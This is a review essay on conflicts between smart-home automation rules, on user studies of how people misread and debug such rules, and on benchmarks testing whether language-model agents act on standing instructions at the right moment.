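A rule that turns on a heater can trigger a rule that opens a window above 30°C. The two rules share no device and are connected only through the temperature of the room, so comparing their text would not reveal the link. Office orders can also interact through a shared quantity, such as the bank balance. Paying invoices lowers the balance, which might trigger an order to chase customers for money.

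In *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* (2021), Ozmen, Celik and colleagues ran each of 14 controllable devices in a real house for 30 minutes, recorded how it affected six sensors, and built a model of the effects. Their tool, IoTSeer, then searched for times at which 39 popular apps could start and produce an unwanted result. It found 16 such results, and the team reproduced all of them in the house.

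A robot vacuum set off five unintended actions. An app started the vacuum when the owner left home, and a motion sensor detected it. Other apps responded by unlocking the patio door, turning on the heater, a light and the television, and phoning the owner. In another case, the combined noise of the air conditioner, washing machine and dryer set off three apps that listened for sound.

In the vacuum case, every rule worked as written, but the person who wrote "unlock the door when there is motion" was thinking of someone coming home, not a vacuum. IoTSeer can tell intended effects from unintended ones only because the researchers had labelled which effects each app was meant to respond to. For example, a heater is meant to change a thermometer's reading, but a vacuum isn't meant to trigger the rule that unlocks the door.

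The strength of an effect also matters. The oven warmed the room, but not enough to trigger anything by itself. A tool that links every heat source to every thermometer will therefore give false alarms. Ozmen and colleagues estimated that IoTMon, an earlier tool that infers links from the apps' descriptions, would find 2 of the 16 problems in this house and raise 18 false alarms.

The links also changed when the researchers moved the television and two sensors. Three of the old links disappeared, and the washing machine and the dryer could now each set off the sound sensor on their own. A set of rules that passed a check in one arrangement may fail after somebody moves a sensor, even if the rules haven't changed.

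### How iRuler searches for interference

In November 2019, Wang and colleagues presented iRuler, a tool that searches a collection of rules for interference. Two rules illustrate its method. One turns on the heater when the user says "Alexa, trigger heater", and the other opens the window when the temperature exceeds 30°C.

The tool first splits each rule into its trigger, any condition, the device it controls and the command. It then builds a model of the home as a set of states and the possible steps between them. A state records the value of everything relevant at one moment, such as "heater off, 20°C, window closed". A command moves the model to a new state. The passing of time does too, because a running heater raises the temperature at a set rate. The model gives each room its own temperature, so a heater in the bedroom does not affect a thermometer in the kitchen.

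To keep the number of states manageable, time and temperature jump straight to the values that the rules mention. The example then has three steps:

1. The user speaks, and the state becomes "heater on, 20°C, window closed".
2. Time passes, and the state becomes "heater on, above 30°C, window closed".
3. The window rule fires, and the state becomes "heater on, above 30°C, window open".

For this to work, the model has to include the links between actions and triggers. On IFTTT these are often hidden, because outsiders can't see how a service works. A service might offer the action "lock a device" and the triggers "device locked" and "humidity rises", but the action can set off only the first trigger. When Wang and colleagues assumed that every action could set off every trigger in the same service, they got 6,637 links, many of them false.

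They therefore trained a classifier to predict the links from the services' published descriptions. It compared the verb and object in an action's description with those in a trigger's, using measures of similar meaning and facts such as that a lock is part of a door. For training and testing, the researchers labelled the links in 512 services by hand, which took about 45 hours. The version they preferred removed 72% of the false links and missed 9.2% of the true ones. It would probably do worse on new services, because these figures cover all 512, including the 374 used for training. A current language model would probably do better than this 2019 technology, which tended to treat "open" and "close" as similar words.

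iRuler searches for a sequence of steps that leads from a starting state to a fault, such as a loop, opposite commands, a cancelled action or a duplicate. A solver discards any sequence whose conditions can't all be true together. The search stops after a set number of steps, 15 in the published example, so finding nothing rules out only the faults that can be reached within that many steps.

### How common is possible interference?

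Wang and colleagues collected 315,393 applets from IFTTT's public pages in October 2018, covering 674 services. About 65% of the rules could directly set off another rule in the collection, and about 3% could do so through the environment. The pages didn't show which applets any one person had installed together, so the researchers had to assemble plausible sets themselves. For their main result, they built sets of 2 to 60 rules, with popular applets more likely to be chosen. They found at least one possible case of interference in 66% of these sets.

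This figure doesn't mean that 66% of homes have a problem. It covers rule sets of very different sizes, and larger ones have more chances to go wrong. The selection method also followed links between rules in the model, which may have favoured rules that affect each other. Wang and colleagues assumed that every link that could operate would, and they acknowledge that the faults they found may be absent from real homes.

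Duplicated actions were the most common fault, and many may be harmless. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues treated each author's public applets as one collection. Almost every collection contained a possible fault, but excluding duplicated actions, the share fell to about one in five among authors with at least ten rules.

The 66% figure may also leave out some faults. The filter code of public applets is private, so the test couldn't look for blocked or bypassed conditions, which a real collection could have.

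### What real users had installed

In *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*, Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues (2020) examined rules that people had actually installed. In April and May 2018 they recruited IFTTT users from online forums about home automation. Participants installed a browser extension that copied their applets, then answered a survey about how they used them and whether anything had gone wrong. The final group had 28 people with 732 applets, an average of 26 each. Splitting the few applets that had several actions gave 743 rules in total.

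The researchers began with the same kind of automatic analysis that earlier work had applied to publicly shared applets. It gives each trigger and action a label for who can observe it and who can cause it, and flags two kinds of rule:

- A *secrecy violation* passes private information to a wider audience, as when a rule posts on Facebook whenever there is motion at the front door.
- An *integrity violation* lets a less trusted source control something important, as when an email containing a keyword unlocks the house.

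The analysis flagged 57% of the rules, close to the 50% that the earlier scan found among shared applets. But when Cobb and colleagues read the flagged rules in context, most looked harmless. Only about 10% of the rules with a possible secrecy violation, or just over 3% of all rules, seemed likely to cause real harm.

Just under 20% of the rules with integrity violations still looked risky. Most of these started an automation outside IFTTT, and the researchers counted them as risky because they couldn't see what that automation did.

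The scan of shared applets flagged rules without knowing how people used them. A rule that saves information to an online folder might leak it if other people can open the folder, but every survey participant asked about such storage said it was private. A rule that sends email might spam the user's friends, but the titles showed that most such rules sent messages to the user. The scan also flagged "Text me if the CDC reports a zombie outbreak". The Centers for Disease Control, a US public health agency, controls that trigger but is unlikely to use it against anyone.

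Four of the 28 participants described a harm or malfunction, none of which came from the violations the analysis had flagged. One participant's door unlocked while they were at Disneyland because their phone reported an old location. Another set up a rule incorrectly and flooded a Twitter account with posts. A third was annoyed by a calendar that recorded every use of the door lock. The fourth found an unwanted Facebook post and was "unsure of which applet did it".

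The automatic analysis also missed some risks. For instance, 22% of the rules had triggers that relatives, visitors or neighbours were especially likely to set off, and these people might not know that somebody else's rule was recording their movements. The analysis had rated about a third of these rules as safe.

Cobb and colleagues analysed each rule separately, so their study can't confirm or refute the 66% for interference between rules. The figures from these studies measure different things:

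| Figure | What the researchers examined | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | Rule sets that Wang and colleagues assembled | Sets with possible interference between rules |
| 16 | One house that Ozmen and colleagues equipped | Unwanted interactions that the researchers produced on purpose |
| 57% | 743 rules in Cobb and colleagues' study | Single rules that might leak information or give control to an outsider |
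| 4 of 28 | Survey answers in the same study | People who reported a harm or malfunction |

Only the last row counts harm in ordinary use, and it covers harm of any kind. The unexplained Facebook post comes closest to a report of rules interfering with each other, but a single badly written rule may have caused it. The group was also small and unusual. All but one of the participants were men, they were keen enough to join specialist forums, and people put off automation by a bad experience would probably not have taken part.

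### Giving a language model a map of the home

*SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) addresses the problem that automation rules omit facts about the home. Suppose a security camera gets its power from a smart plug. One rule turns the plug off at night to save energy, and another turns the camera on when everyone is away. Neither rule mentions the other's device, but when everyone is away at night, the camera has no power.

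SHACR gives a language model a graph of the home, in which points represent rooms, devices, device states, quantities such as temperature, and the parts of each rule. Lines between the points show how they are related. The most important type of line, AFFECTS, records that operating one thing changes another, for example that the plug's power changes the camera's power. The model receives the part of the graph for one apartment and looks for three classes of conflict:

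- In a *logical* conflict, two rules set the same device to incompatible values.
- In a *semantic* conflict, one rule changes a quantity such as temperature, and this activates another rule with an unwanted result. The heater and the window belong here, although the link between them is physical in the everyday sense.
- In a *physical* conflict, a longer chain through devices and states leads to an unsafe result. The vacuum and the door are an example, as are the plug and the camera.

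The test set had 203 rules in 70 simulated apartments. Marghalani and colleagues took the rules from public collections and official documentation and adapted them where necessary. Eighty-eight of the rules were part of a conflict: 38 logical, 31 semantic and 19 physical.

SHACR used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. Two baselines gave a language model only the text of the rules, one using Claude Sonnet 4 and the other Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The remaining two, IoTC² and VISCR, were older methods that use no language model, and the researchers rebuilt them from published descriptions. In the results below, precision is the share of flagged rules that were in conflict, recall is the share of conflicting rules that the method flagged, and F1 combines the two.

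| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHACR | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Gemini, rule text only | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Claude, rule text only | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| IoTC² | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| VISCR | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

Claude missed 18 conflicting rules with the graph and 46 without it. SHACR's recall was highest for logical conflicts (0.89) and lowest for semantic ones (0.52). Its recall for physical conflicts was 0.77, but that figure is based on 26 cases, while the description of the test set lists 19.

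Marghalani and colleagues conclude that the graph matters more than the choice of model or prompt. The comparison doesn't quite show this, because the graph contains facts that the text-only models weren't given. Telling a model in plain sentences that the camera gets its power from the plug might help just as much. A fair test would give the same facts to models with and without the graph.

They also write that, without the graph, neither model can follow a chain such as the one from the vacuum to the door. This seems too strong as a general claim about indirect conflicts. Gemini correctly flagged 56 rules, and only 38 rules were in logical conflicts, so at least 18 of the 56 were in semantic or physical conflicts. It may have flagged some of those for the wrong reason.

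SHACR's F1 rose to 0.95, with no false alarms, when the researchers added seven worked examples to the prompt. But they had chosen four of these to correct the kinds of false alarm that SHACR had raised on the same test set, and they say the perfect precision is probably optimistic. The apartments also averaged fewer than three rules each, which makes about three pairs of rules. Cobb and colleagues' participants averaged 26 applets, which makes 325 pairs.

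The researchers count it as a harmless false alarm when one rule turns a plant light on below 200 lux, a unit of brightness, and another turns it off above 800. Chi and colleagues give almost the same pair, on below 30 lux and off above 50, as an example of a loop. The rules loop only if the lamp is bright enough, and close enough to the sensor, to push the reading over the upper limit. Predicting this takes measurements, so it isn't enough to record that the lamp affects the brightness.

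SHACR also proposes repairs, such as adding a condition so that two rules can't run together. It applies a repair only if the user approves, and then checks the two rules again. As Marghalani and colleagues describe it, this second check looks for contradictory actions on a shared device. It could confirm that a logical conflict has gone, but the plug and camera rules would pass it even before a repair. The evaluation measured only detection, not how often the repairs work.

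## Why do people miss faults in the rules they write?

Tools that search home automations for interference mostly leave users to judge whether an interaction is a fault. This makes sense only if users can work out what their rules will do. Controlled studies suggest that they often can't, even when they have only a few short rules to read and know that something is wrong.

### Moments, states and actions that last

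In two user studies, Huang and Cakmak found that people interpreted the same rules inconsistently and made errors when writing rules for a given behaviour. They examined the confusion between events and states, and a less obvious one among three kinds of action. An *instantaneous* action, such as sending an email, is over at once. An *extended* action, such as brewing coffee, takes time and then ends by itself. A *sustained* action, such as turning on a light, lasts until something reverses it. People who overlook these differences may write a rule to turn the lights on at 6 PM but none to turn them off.

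Combining two triggers causes more trouble. *Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces* (Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner, 2019) repeats an example from Huang and Cakmak's work: "If I arrive at work and it is 9am, then send myself an email". The person writing this rule wants a record of being on time. But if both parts are events, the email goes out only when the person arrives just as the clock turns nine, so someone who arrives at 8:50 gets no email. If both parts are states, as in "If the door is open and the light is on", it is unclear whether to act once, when both become true, or continuously while they stay true.

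People can easily mistake a rule that acts at one moment for one that stays in force. *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming* (McCall, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Bob, who has one rule that locks his door at 7 PM and another that unlocks it when he arrives home. He comes home at 8 and assumes that the first rule will lock the door behind him, but 7 PM has passed, so the door stays unlocked. McCall and colleagues classify this as a case of opposite commands, but the rules fire an hour apart and each works as written. Bob has read "at 7 PM" as "from 7 PM onwards", and he needs a third rule that locks the door once he is inside.

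Clearer wording may help people spot faults, though the evidence is mixed. Zancanaro and colleagues (2022) found some evidence that people identified faulty rules more accurately after reading an explicit description of how the system evaluates rules. They also found that "when" and "while" helped people distinguish events from states. However, *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* reports that people liked "when" for events, but that it may be no better than "if" at helping them distinguish events from states.

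### Recognising a fault

Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, tested whether faults make rules harder to understand. They first categorised the ways rules can refer to time, called *temporal paradigms*. They then identified ten classes of bug related to control flow (which rules run, and in what order), timing, or users' inaccurate expectations. In an online study, 153 participants each worked within one paradigm and predicted what ready-made rules would do. Half of the rules contained a bug. For most of the ten classes, the bug made the rule's behaviour harder to predict correctly. Users who check a rule by imagining what it will do are therefore likely to be less accurate when the rule contains a bug.

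McCall and colleagues later tested how well people recognise specific faults, including four that they trace partly to Brackenbury and colleagues' work: loops, opposite commands, rules without their natural pair, and rules that ignore how long an action takes. The 273 participants were smart-home users in the United States. Each was randomly assigned four faults. For each fault, they read a definition and an example, then chose which of four small sets of rules contained it, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. For some faults, participants repeated the task with new rules.

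| Pattern | Correct, first task | Correct, second task |
|---|---|---|
| Different triggers, same action | 83% | Not tested |
| Loop | 81% | 47% |
| Action that takes time | 52% | 15% |
| Opposite commands | 51% | 48% |
| One rule triggers another | 37% | Not tested |
| Missing pair | 30% | 46% |

Scores for loops and actions that take time varied so much between tasks that one example is a poor measure of how well people understand a class of fault. The 15% score is worse than guessing, so a wrong answer must have looked more convincing than the right one. Still, people generally did well when rules visibly shared an action and badly when they had to work out that one rule would trigger another.

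Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. For the pattern in which one rule triggers another, 58% called the definition easy or very easy to understand, but only 37% found the right rules. Previous experience with automation or computing made little difference on most tasks.

Only 41% said they would always want to avoid opposite commands, and only 31% said this of loops. McCall and colleagues suggest that some people may have uses for these patterns, or may not recognise them as a problem from the description and example. For opposite commands, misunderstanding seems more likely, since about half the participants couldn't identify them.

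### What rule editors prevent

A rule editor could catch some errors while the user is still writing. In January 2019, Palekar and colleagues checked whether eight commercial platforms, including Amazon Alexa, Google Home and IFTTT, did this. They collected nine classes of error from earlier research, and two researchers independently tried example rules on each platform. The results show which errors were possible, but no ordinary users took part, so they don't show how often people made them.

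| Error | Example | Platforms that allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing reversal | Lights go on at 6 PM, but no rule turns them off | 8 |
| Interaction | One rule locks the doors at night, another unlocks them when someone comes home | 8 |
| Secrecy violation | A private message becomes a public post | 8 |
| Integrity violation | A stranger's photo turns on a light | 7 |
| Chaining | One rule's action triggers another rule | 6 |
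| Missing action | A rule locks the front and back doors but not the basement door | 6 |
| Missing trigger | The porch light goes off at 11 PM while the owner is still out | 3 |
| Two events | The user arrives at work and the clock turns nine | 0 |
| Two states | The door is open and the light is on | 0 |

Only two platforms, Stringify and SmartRules, deliberately prevented any of these errors, and they prevented only the last two. In other cases where an error was impossible, the platform lacked the feature needed to make it.

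Preventing users from combining triggers doesn't always protect them from the effects of a missing one. Palekar and colleagues count the missing trigger as impossible on Alexa, which did not let users combine triggers. But if a rule turned the porch light off at 11, an owner who came home later would still find the porch dark, and couldn't add "and I am home" to the rule.

Palekar and colleagues' 2019 analysis of what software can detect is still useful, though the platforms will have changed since then. Software can recognise a rule with two events or two states from its form alone, and refuse it. It can also detect possible chains, interactions, missing reversals and violations, but only the user can say whether they are intended. It can't detect a missing trigger or action from the rule alone, because nothing in "lock the front and back doors" shows that the owner also meant the basement.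 Palekar and colleagues suggest comparing each rule with those of many other users. For example, if most people who turn lights on at a set time also turn them off, the editor could suggest adding a rule to turn them off. They also warn that people tire of prompts.

### Finding the cause and repairing it

In *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) followed people from noticing a fault to repairing it. Thirty participants spent a total of 84 hours in a simulated 3-D home. Each tried to fix five faults, such as a blind that opened when it was dark outside and a garage door that sometimes stayed open.

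Ten participants had only an ordinary rule editor. On four of the five tasks, at most two of them produced a completely correct repair. Five succeeded on the easiest task, which required only changing a time from 6:20 PM to 4 PM. All ten had a short description of the problem and had gone through a routine designed to expose it, which is more help than a person at home would often have.

In 21 of these 50 sessions, people misunderstood the parts of a single rule, and none of the 21 ended in a completely correct repair. Three examples show what went wrong:

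- Some people thought that "IF brightness goes below level 3" applied for as long as the room was dark, not just at the moment when the brightness dropped.
- Some added "WHILE the clock is 10pm" to a rule because they wanted it to run at 10 PM as well. The addition stopped the rule from running at almost any time.
- One person wrote a rule to arm the alarm at 11 PM "WHILE the gate is closed", and expected it to close the gate too.

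The distinction is easy to muddle. When Zhang and colleagues describe their tutorial, they pair IF with states and WHILE with events, the reverse of their own definition. This is probably a slip in the write-up, because they later say the tutorial taught IF correctly.

Some participants also made a mistake much like Bob's, thinking that one rule could cancel another. To keep the blind shut at night, they added a rule that closed it at 10 PM, but the original rule could still open it afterwards. Programming experience sometimes made the task harder. Seven of the ten gave up on the garage door because they wanted a loop that would keep checking a sensor, which the platform didn't support, and six of those seven had programmed before. A single rule that closed the door when the sensor stopped detecting anything would have worked.

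The other 20 participants had software that proposed repairs. Ten of them used a timeline to mark when a device had acted wrongly or failed to act. For the other ten, the software inferred these times from people's actions, such as closing a blind within a minute of it opening automatically. The software then searched for rule changes that would have fixed enough of the mistakes, and listed the candidates.

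Participants with the timeline did significantly better than those with the ordinary editor on three of the five tasks. Those who relied on inference did significantly better on only one. When the entrance gate stayed open overnight, people discovered the fault only the next morning, so they made no immediate correction, and the software found no correct repair in any of the ten sessions. An agent that treats silence as approval could make the same mistake with a payment that nobody checks until the end of the month.

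Proposed repairs helped even people who misunderstood the rules. Among sessions with the kind of confusion that had always led to failure in the ordinary editor, 14 of 23 succeeded with the timeline and 12 of 20 with inference. But people often misread rules they hadn't written, for example by taking "above" for "below". Zhang and colleagues counted 28 misreadings with the timeline and 18 with inference, compared with one in the ordinary editor. In 10 of the 100 sessions with proposed repairs, people rejected every correct repair. The software could also show how each repair would have changed past events, but people looked at this display in only 9 sessions.

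The same problem could arise when a person asks an AI system to write the rules. *SecureTAP* (Di Serio, Gallo and Paternò, 2025) describes a conversational agent that helps people create and change home automations. Its users have less to write, but they still need to recognise when a rule is not what they asked for.

### Warnings and simulations

A system can also warn people when they add a faulty rule, before it does harm. Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello (2019), in *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules*, tested a prototype called EUDebug that compares each new rule with the existing ones. If it finds a problem, it names the rules involved and offers a step-by-step simulation.

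Fifteen university students with no programming background entered 12 rules from a sheet of paper. The rules produced five problems, and the students could keep or discard the rule that completed each problem.

| Problem | Kept the rule | Discarded it | Used the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving home turns a lamp both on and off | 1 | 14 | 5 |
| Leaving work locks a door, which arms a camera, which unlocks the door | 0 | 15 | 5 |
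| Arriving home turns a lamp on and also starts a colour display | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Playing a song leads to two similar tweets | 2 | 13 | 8 |
| A photo circulates endlessly among three services | 3 | 12 | 7 |

Most of these decisions look sensible. The students tolerated a harmless overlap between lamp settings but didn't want to post twice on Twitter. A tool that gave the same warning for every duplicate would annoy people by flagging harmless ones like the lamp settings.

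The students' explanations were less reliable than their decisions. All 15 discarded the rule that unlocked the office door, but four considered only that rule and missed the chain leading to it. Only nine explained the photo loop correctly. Two students who discarded its last rule thought the photo would merely appear twice on Facebook.

The simulation may have helped with the loop. Five of the seven students who used it explained the loop correctly, compared with four of the eight who saw only the warning. For contradictory commands, 80% were correct with the simulation and 85% without it. The groups were tiny, and students chose whether to open the simulation, so the difference may come from who chose it. Some said the simulation reminded them of a rule they had entered earlier, which would probably help more with rules that are months old.

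Corno and colleagues had no comparison group without warnings, so their study can't show how many problems the students would have noticed alone. The students also had no reason to care about the rules. Someone who had written a rule to solve a real problem might be less willing to discard it.

More detailed feedback isn't always more helpful. McCall and colleagues asked people to add a missing rule after receiving one of three kinds of feedback. In a task about windows, 50% wrote the right rule when the tool described the situation that needed it, compared with 19% when it reported only that a rule was missing and 20% when it gave the full sequence of events. In a task about temperature, the figures were 73%, 62% and 57%, in the same order. When the fault was in an existing rule, the kind of feedback made no significant difference.

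### Asking people what they want

Another approach is to ask people for a general statement of what they want and let software check the rules against it. McCall and colleagues asked 174 other smart-home users to write such statements by filling in blanks in sentences, and success depended heavily on the wording. For a goal of keeping the windows closed in the rain, 98% correctly completed "I [always/never] want __", but only 37% correctly completed "__ and __ should [always/never] occur together". Nobody who chose "always" in the second sentence got it right, apparently because they read it as an if-then rule, when it means that neither thing may happen without the other.

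People often preferred the template "Whenever __ make sure that __", but nobody filled it in correctly when the goal was to keep a room below 73°F at night. So people may prefer a wording that they can't use correctly.

Even a well-formed statement can miss what the person wants. In an example from McCall and colleagues, Bob might write that the door should never be unlocked after 7 PM. Taken literally, this forbids the rule that lets him in at 8. He would probably find it easier to answer "When you come home after 7, should the door lock again behind you?"

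### What this means for an agent's questions

These studies used structured rules in surveys, simulators and laboratories, so applying their findings to an agent that follows ordinary sentences takes some extrapolation. Still, they suggest that the agent should ask about a specific case. For the office manager's orders, it could ask, "A $300 invoice has arrived on the 27th. Should I pay it now or wait for your approval?" The manager can answer without knowing what a trigger is. If the agent asked whether the invoice and month-end orders conflict, the manager would have to do the kind of analysis that about half of McCall and colleagues' participants got wrong. Palekar and colleagues also propose questions about specific cases, such as whether a door should be locked at 9 PM, but did not test them.

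One answer may not settle the general rule. If the manager says to pay the $300 invoice, it's still unclear whether the agent should pay one for $450, or whether this supplier is a special case. A second question about a case near the likely boundary could help, though too many questions would cause the fatigue that Palekar and colleagues warn about.

The question should also include the older order, because the manager may have forgotten it. If there is a loop, the agent should say that the emails will continue until somebody stops them. A warning about "duplicate replies" would invite the misunderstanding that the two students had about Facebook.

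If the agent proposes a new wording, asking "Is this right?" is a weak check, because people misread rules written for them and overestimate how well they understand them. A better message states what the change would do, such as "With this change, I would have held these two payments last month. Is that what you want?" Showing this in a separate display may not be enough, since participants in Zhang and colleagues' study seldom opened the one they had.

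When a manager discovers a fault late, the agent could show a dated list of its actions and ask which were wrong and what was missing. This resembles the timeline that worked best in Zhang and colleagues' study. But people using the timeline averaged about 11 minutes per task, compared with 5 in the ordinary editor, so a manager might do this for a wrong payment but not for a curt email.

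## Do agents act on an order at the right moment and in the right situation?

An agent can ask a good question about an order only if it notices that the order applies. Noticing this is harder than remembering the order. In recent tests, language models could nearly always repeat a stored instruction when asked, but they often failed to act on it when its trigger occurred, or acted on it in a situation that the person who gave it never had in mind.

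### Choosing which instructions apply

In the easiest version of the task, a person makes a request and the agent picks out the stored instructions that apply to it. *Interpreting User Requests in the Context of Natural Language Standing Instructions* (Moghe, Xia and colleagues, 2023) presents an early test built from about 2,400 short conversations in which a user wants a flight, a film or something similar. Each conversation comes with a profile of about ten standing instructions, and on average about two are relevant. The model has to write the exact commands for a search or booking service, including details found only in the instructions.

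Some instructions apply only because of another instruction. In one profile, one instruction lists American Airlines as the user's preferred airline, and another is to choose economy when flying with American. If the user asks for a ticket to San Francisco without mentioning an airline or class, the model has to choose the airline before it can tell that the economy instruction applies.

GPT-4, the strongest model tested, picked exactly the right instructions in 68.5% of conversations and wrote exactly the right commands in 46%. Even when given the right instructions, it got only 58.5% of the commands right, so many of the errors came from carrying out instructions rather than choosing them. One wrong detail failed the whole answer. GPT-4 did best when each detail came directly from a single instruction (up to 70.8%) and worst when an instruction linked two services, such as searching for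 a hotel whenever the user books event tickets (at most 16.1%).

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model would probably do much better. But the test was easier than office work in two ways. The irrelevant instructions came from unrelated subjects, such as an instruction about films in a conversation about flights, while the office manager's five orders nearly all concern email and payments. The user's request also made the subject clear. Nobody makes a request when a supplier's invoice arrives, so the agent has to connect it with the order about invoices unprompted.

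### Acting without a request

Psychologists use the term *prospective memory* for remembering to carry out an intention at the right time or when the right event occurs. They contrast it with *retrospective memory*, which is recalling something from the past.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TriggerBench*, tested prospective memory in language models with 1,265 tasks based on 488 scenarios. In one example, a user mentions that a cello is in the trunk of the taxi. The conversation moves on to other things, and then the user says, "I've arrived." The model should mention the cello, though nobody asked for a reminder. The tasks come in three variants:

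- In a *clean* task, the trigger arrives by itself.
- In an *overloaded* task, the same message also contains an unrelated request, which could distract the model.
- In a *negative* task, something has already removed the reason for the reminder. For example, the user has switched a security setting back on, so the model should say nothing about it.

| Model | Reminded, clean | Reminded, overloaded | Stayed silent, negative |
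|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8% | 64.6% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% |

With high reasoning, GPT-5.2 gave the reminder in 98% of clean cases but stayed silent in only 44% of the cases where it should have. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such models may have adopted an "always-remind" habit. If GPT-5.2 has this habit, reasoning did not cause it, because the model stayed silent just as rarely with reasoning turned off. Reasoning mostly helped the model notice triggers that came with another request.

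GPT-5.2's overall score of 83.2% makes it look better than this because 976 of the 1,265 tasks call for a reminder. A model that gave a reminder on every task, and always the right one when one was needed, would score 77%. Every model in the main comparison except GPT-5.2 with reasoning on scored lower than that.

A standing order should be easier to follow than these tasks suggest, because the person has asked for something. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding a plain request to the original message, like "give me a heads-up if I forget". On clean tasks about changes such as an object left somewhere, GPT-4.1's success rose from 57.4% to 100%. When the trigger came with another request, it rose from 25.0% to only 60.2%. When the model should have stayed silent, it did so 73.2% of the time, down from 82.4%. The request apparently made GPT-4.1 more likely to speak in general, as well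 as better at noticing when it should.

### What makes an agent miss its cue

Forgetting the facts explains little of this. When Zhang and colleagues stretched the conversations to 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, GPT-4o still correctly answered at least 98% of direct questions, such as where the cello was. But its rate of unprompted reminders fell from over 90% in the shortest version to under 40%. So asking an agent to recite its orders is a poor test of whether it will follow them.

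Hard work before the trigger also seems to matter. In another experiment, a Qwen reasoning model had to solve a competition mathematics problem between learning the fact and meeting the trigger. It gave the reminder about 76% of the time after problems that needed the shortest solutions, and about 40% after those that needed the longest. Among solutions of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, it gave the reminder 47.1% of the time after a correct answer and 37.8% after a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues read this as evidence that a struggling model has less capacity to spare. Alternatively, failed solutions may leave more confusing text behind. On either reading, an agent is more likely to miss an order during a long and difficult job.

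How an agent stores its orders also affects whether it acts on them at the right moment. Many memory systems search for stored text that resembles the current message, so "I've arrived" may not retrieve "the cello is in the trunk". With GPT-4.1, a standard search system scored 51.6% overall, compared with 60.0% when the model had the whole conversation and 62.3% for a system that kept important facts permanently in view. This supports OpenClaw's practice of inserting the file of standing orders at every session. However, the system that kept facts in view stayed silent in only 54.7% of negative cases, down from 76.8%. Facts that are always in view may prompt more reminders of every kind, including needless ones.

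### A simulated week

TriggerBench tests one reminder at a time. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests whether agents can manage dozens of intentions at once. It adapts Virtual Week, a board-game-like test that psychologists use to study prospective memory in people, into seven simulated days with 80 steps and 81 scored tasks.

At each step, the agent reads a short piece of story, picks one of three everyday activities, and may also choose actions from a menu. The menu contains decoys and real tasks, some of which may not be due yet. At breakfast, for example, the agent should take an antibiotic but shouldn't yet finish an intake form, because a web portal has to post the form first.

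The agent can detect some triggers only by checking one of eleven channels, such as the clock, the email inbox or the bank balance. Eleven updates during the week cancel, reschedule or replace tasks. Liu and Gabriel ran a program that checked every necessary channel and confirmed that it could complete every uncancelled task on time, so the misses are the agents' errors.

The main score is called Set-F1:

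Set-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of due actions that the agent performed, FP (false positives) is the number of actions it performed that were not due, and FN (false negatives) is the number of due actions it did not perform. False positives are misfires, and false negatives are missed firings. The counts run over the whole week. Here is a small example with three steps from an office:

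| Time | Due | Agent does | TP | FP | FN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Pay an invoice, send a report | Both | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10:00 | Nothing | Pays another invoice | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 11:00 | Forward a receipt, answer a supplier | Forwards the receipt | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Set-F1 is 6 / (6 + 1 + 1), or 0.75. An agent that did nothing would score 0. If each menu listed five actions and an agent performed all of them every time, it would have 4 true positives and 11 false positives, and score 8/19, or 0.42. The score gives no credit for correctly doing nothing, and it weights misfires and missed firings equally.

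PM-Bench's abstract wrongly attributes the paper's best-known result, a score of 65.1%, to its best method, "a GPT-5.4 agent". In the detailed results, 65.1% is the average score of eight models using one setup, in which the agent could turn on periodic reminders to check the hidden channels. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% with that setup, the highest score in the study. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 78.9% without any aid.

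Liu and Gabriel compared several ways of helping the agents:

| Setup | Average Set-F1 | False positives | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 60.0% | 199 | 106 |
| Running to-do list | 62.8% | 134 | 118 |
| Optional periodic reminders | 65.1% | 178 | 130 |
| Automatic reminders every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 422 | 172 |
| Automatic reminders every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 203 |
| A coordinator with three helper agents | 45.2% | 273 | 1,661 |

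The last two columns are totals for all eight models. Without help, each agent queried a hidden channel about 13 times in the week, which is far too rarely to catch everything. Automatic reminders every half hour made the agents check more often. They then completed more of the tasks with hidden triggers, but also performed more than twice as many actions that were not due. The coordinator and its helpers checked far more often than the others but did worst, so the agents needed both to get the information and to decide correctly what to do with it.

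Tasks whose triggers appeared in a hidden channel other than the clock were the hardest. With optional reminders, the agents completed 10% of them on time. In every setup, they completed at most half of the tasks that an update had changed and at most half of those announced on an earlier day. In one run, a task rescheduled to 11:00 came due at the same step as a routine dose of medicine. The agent checked the clock and took the medicine but missed the rescheduled task.

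The ranking of the aids is less certain than these averages suggest, because the study used one simulated week and ran each model once per setup. The smallest Qwen model rose from 42.0% to 71.9% with optional reminders, while a version four times its size got slightly worse. Without that small model, the to-do list would beat optional reminders, 65.0% to 64.1%. The finding that frequent automatic reminders increase misfires is more reliable than the ranking of the two best aids. PM-Bench also gives the agent a turn at every step, so it can't test what happens when a scheduler fails to start the agent.

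### Keeping an intention and judging its moment

Suppose a user asks an agent to share some slides once they have been approved, and a colleague later discusses revisions to them. A memory system that looks for related text will find the request, and the agent may take this as a reason to share the slides even though they have not been approved.

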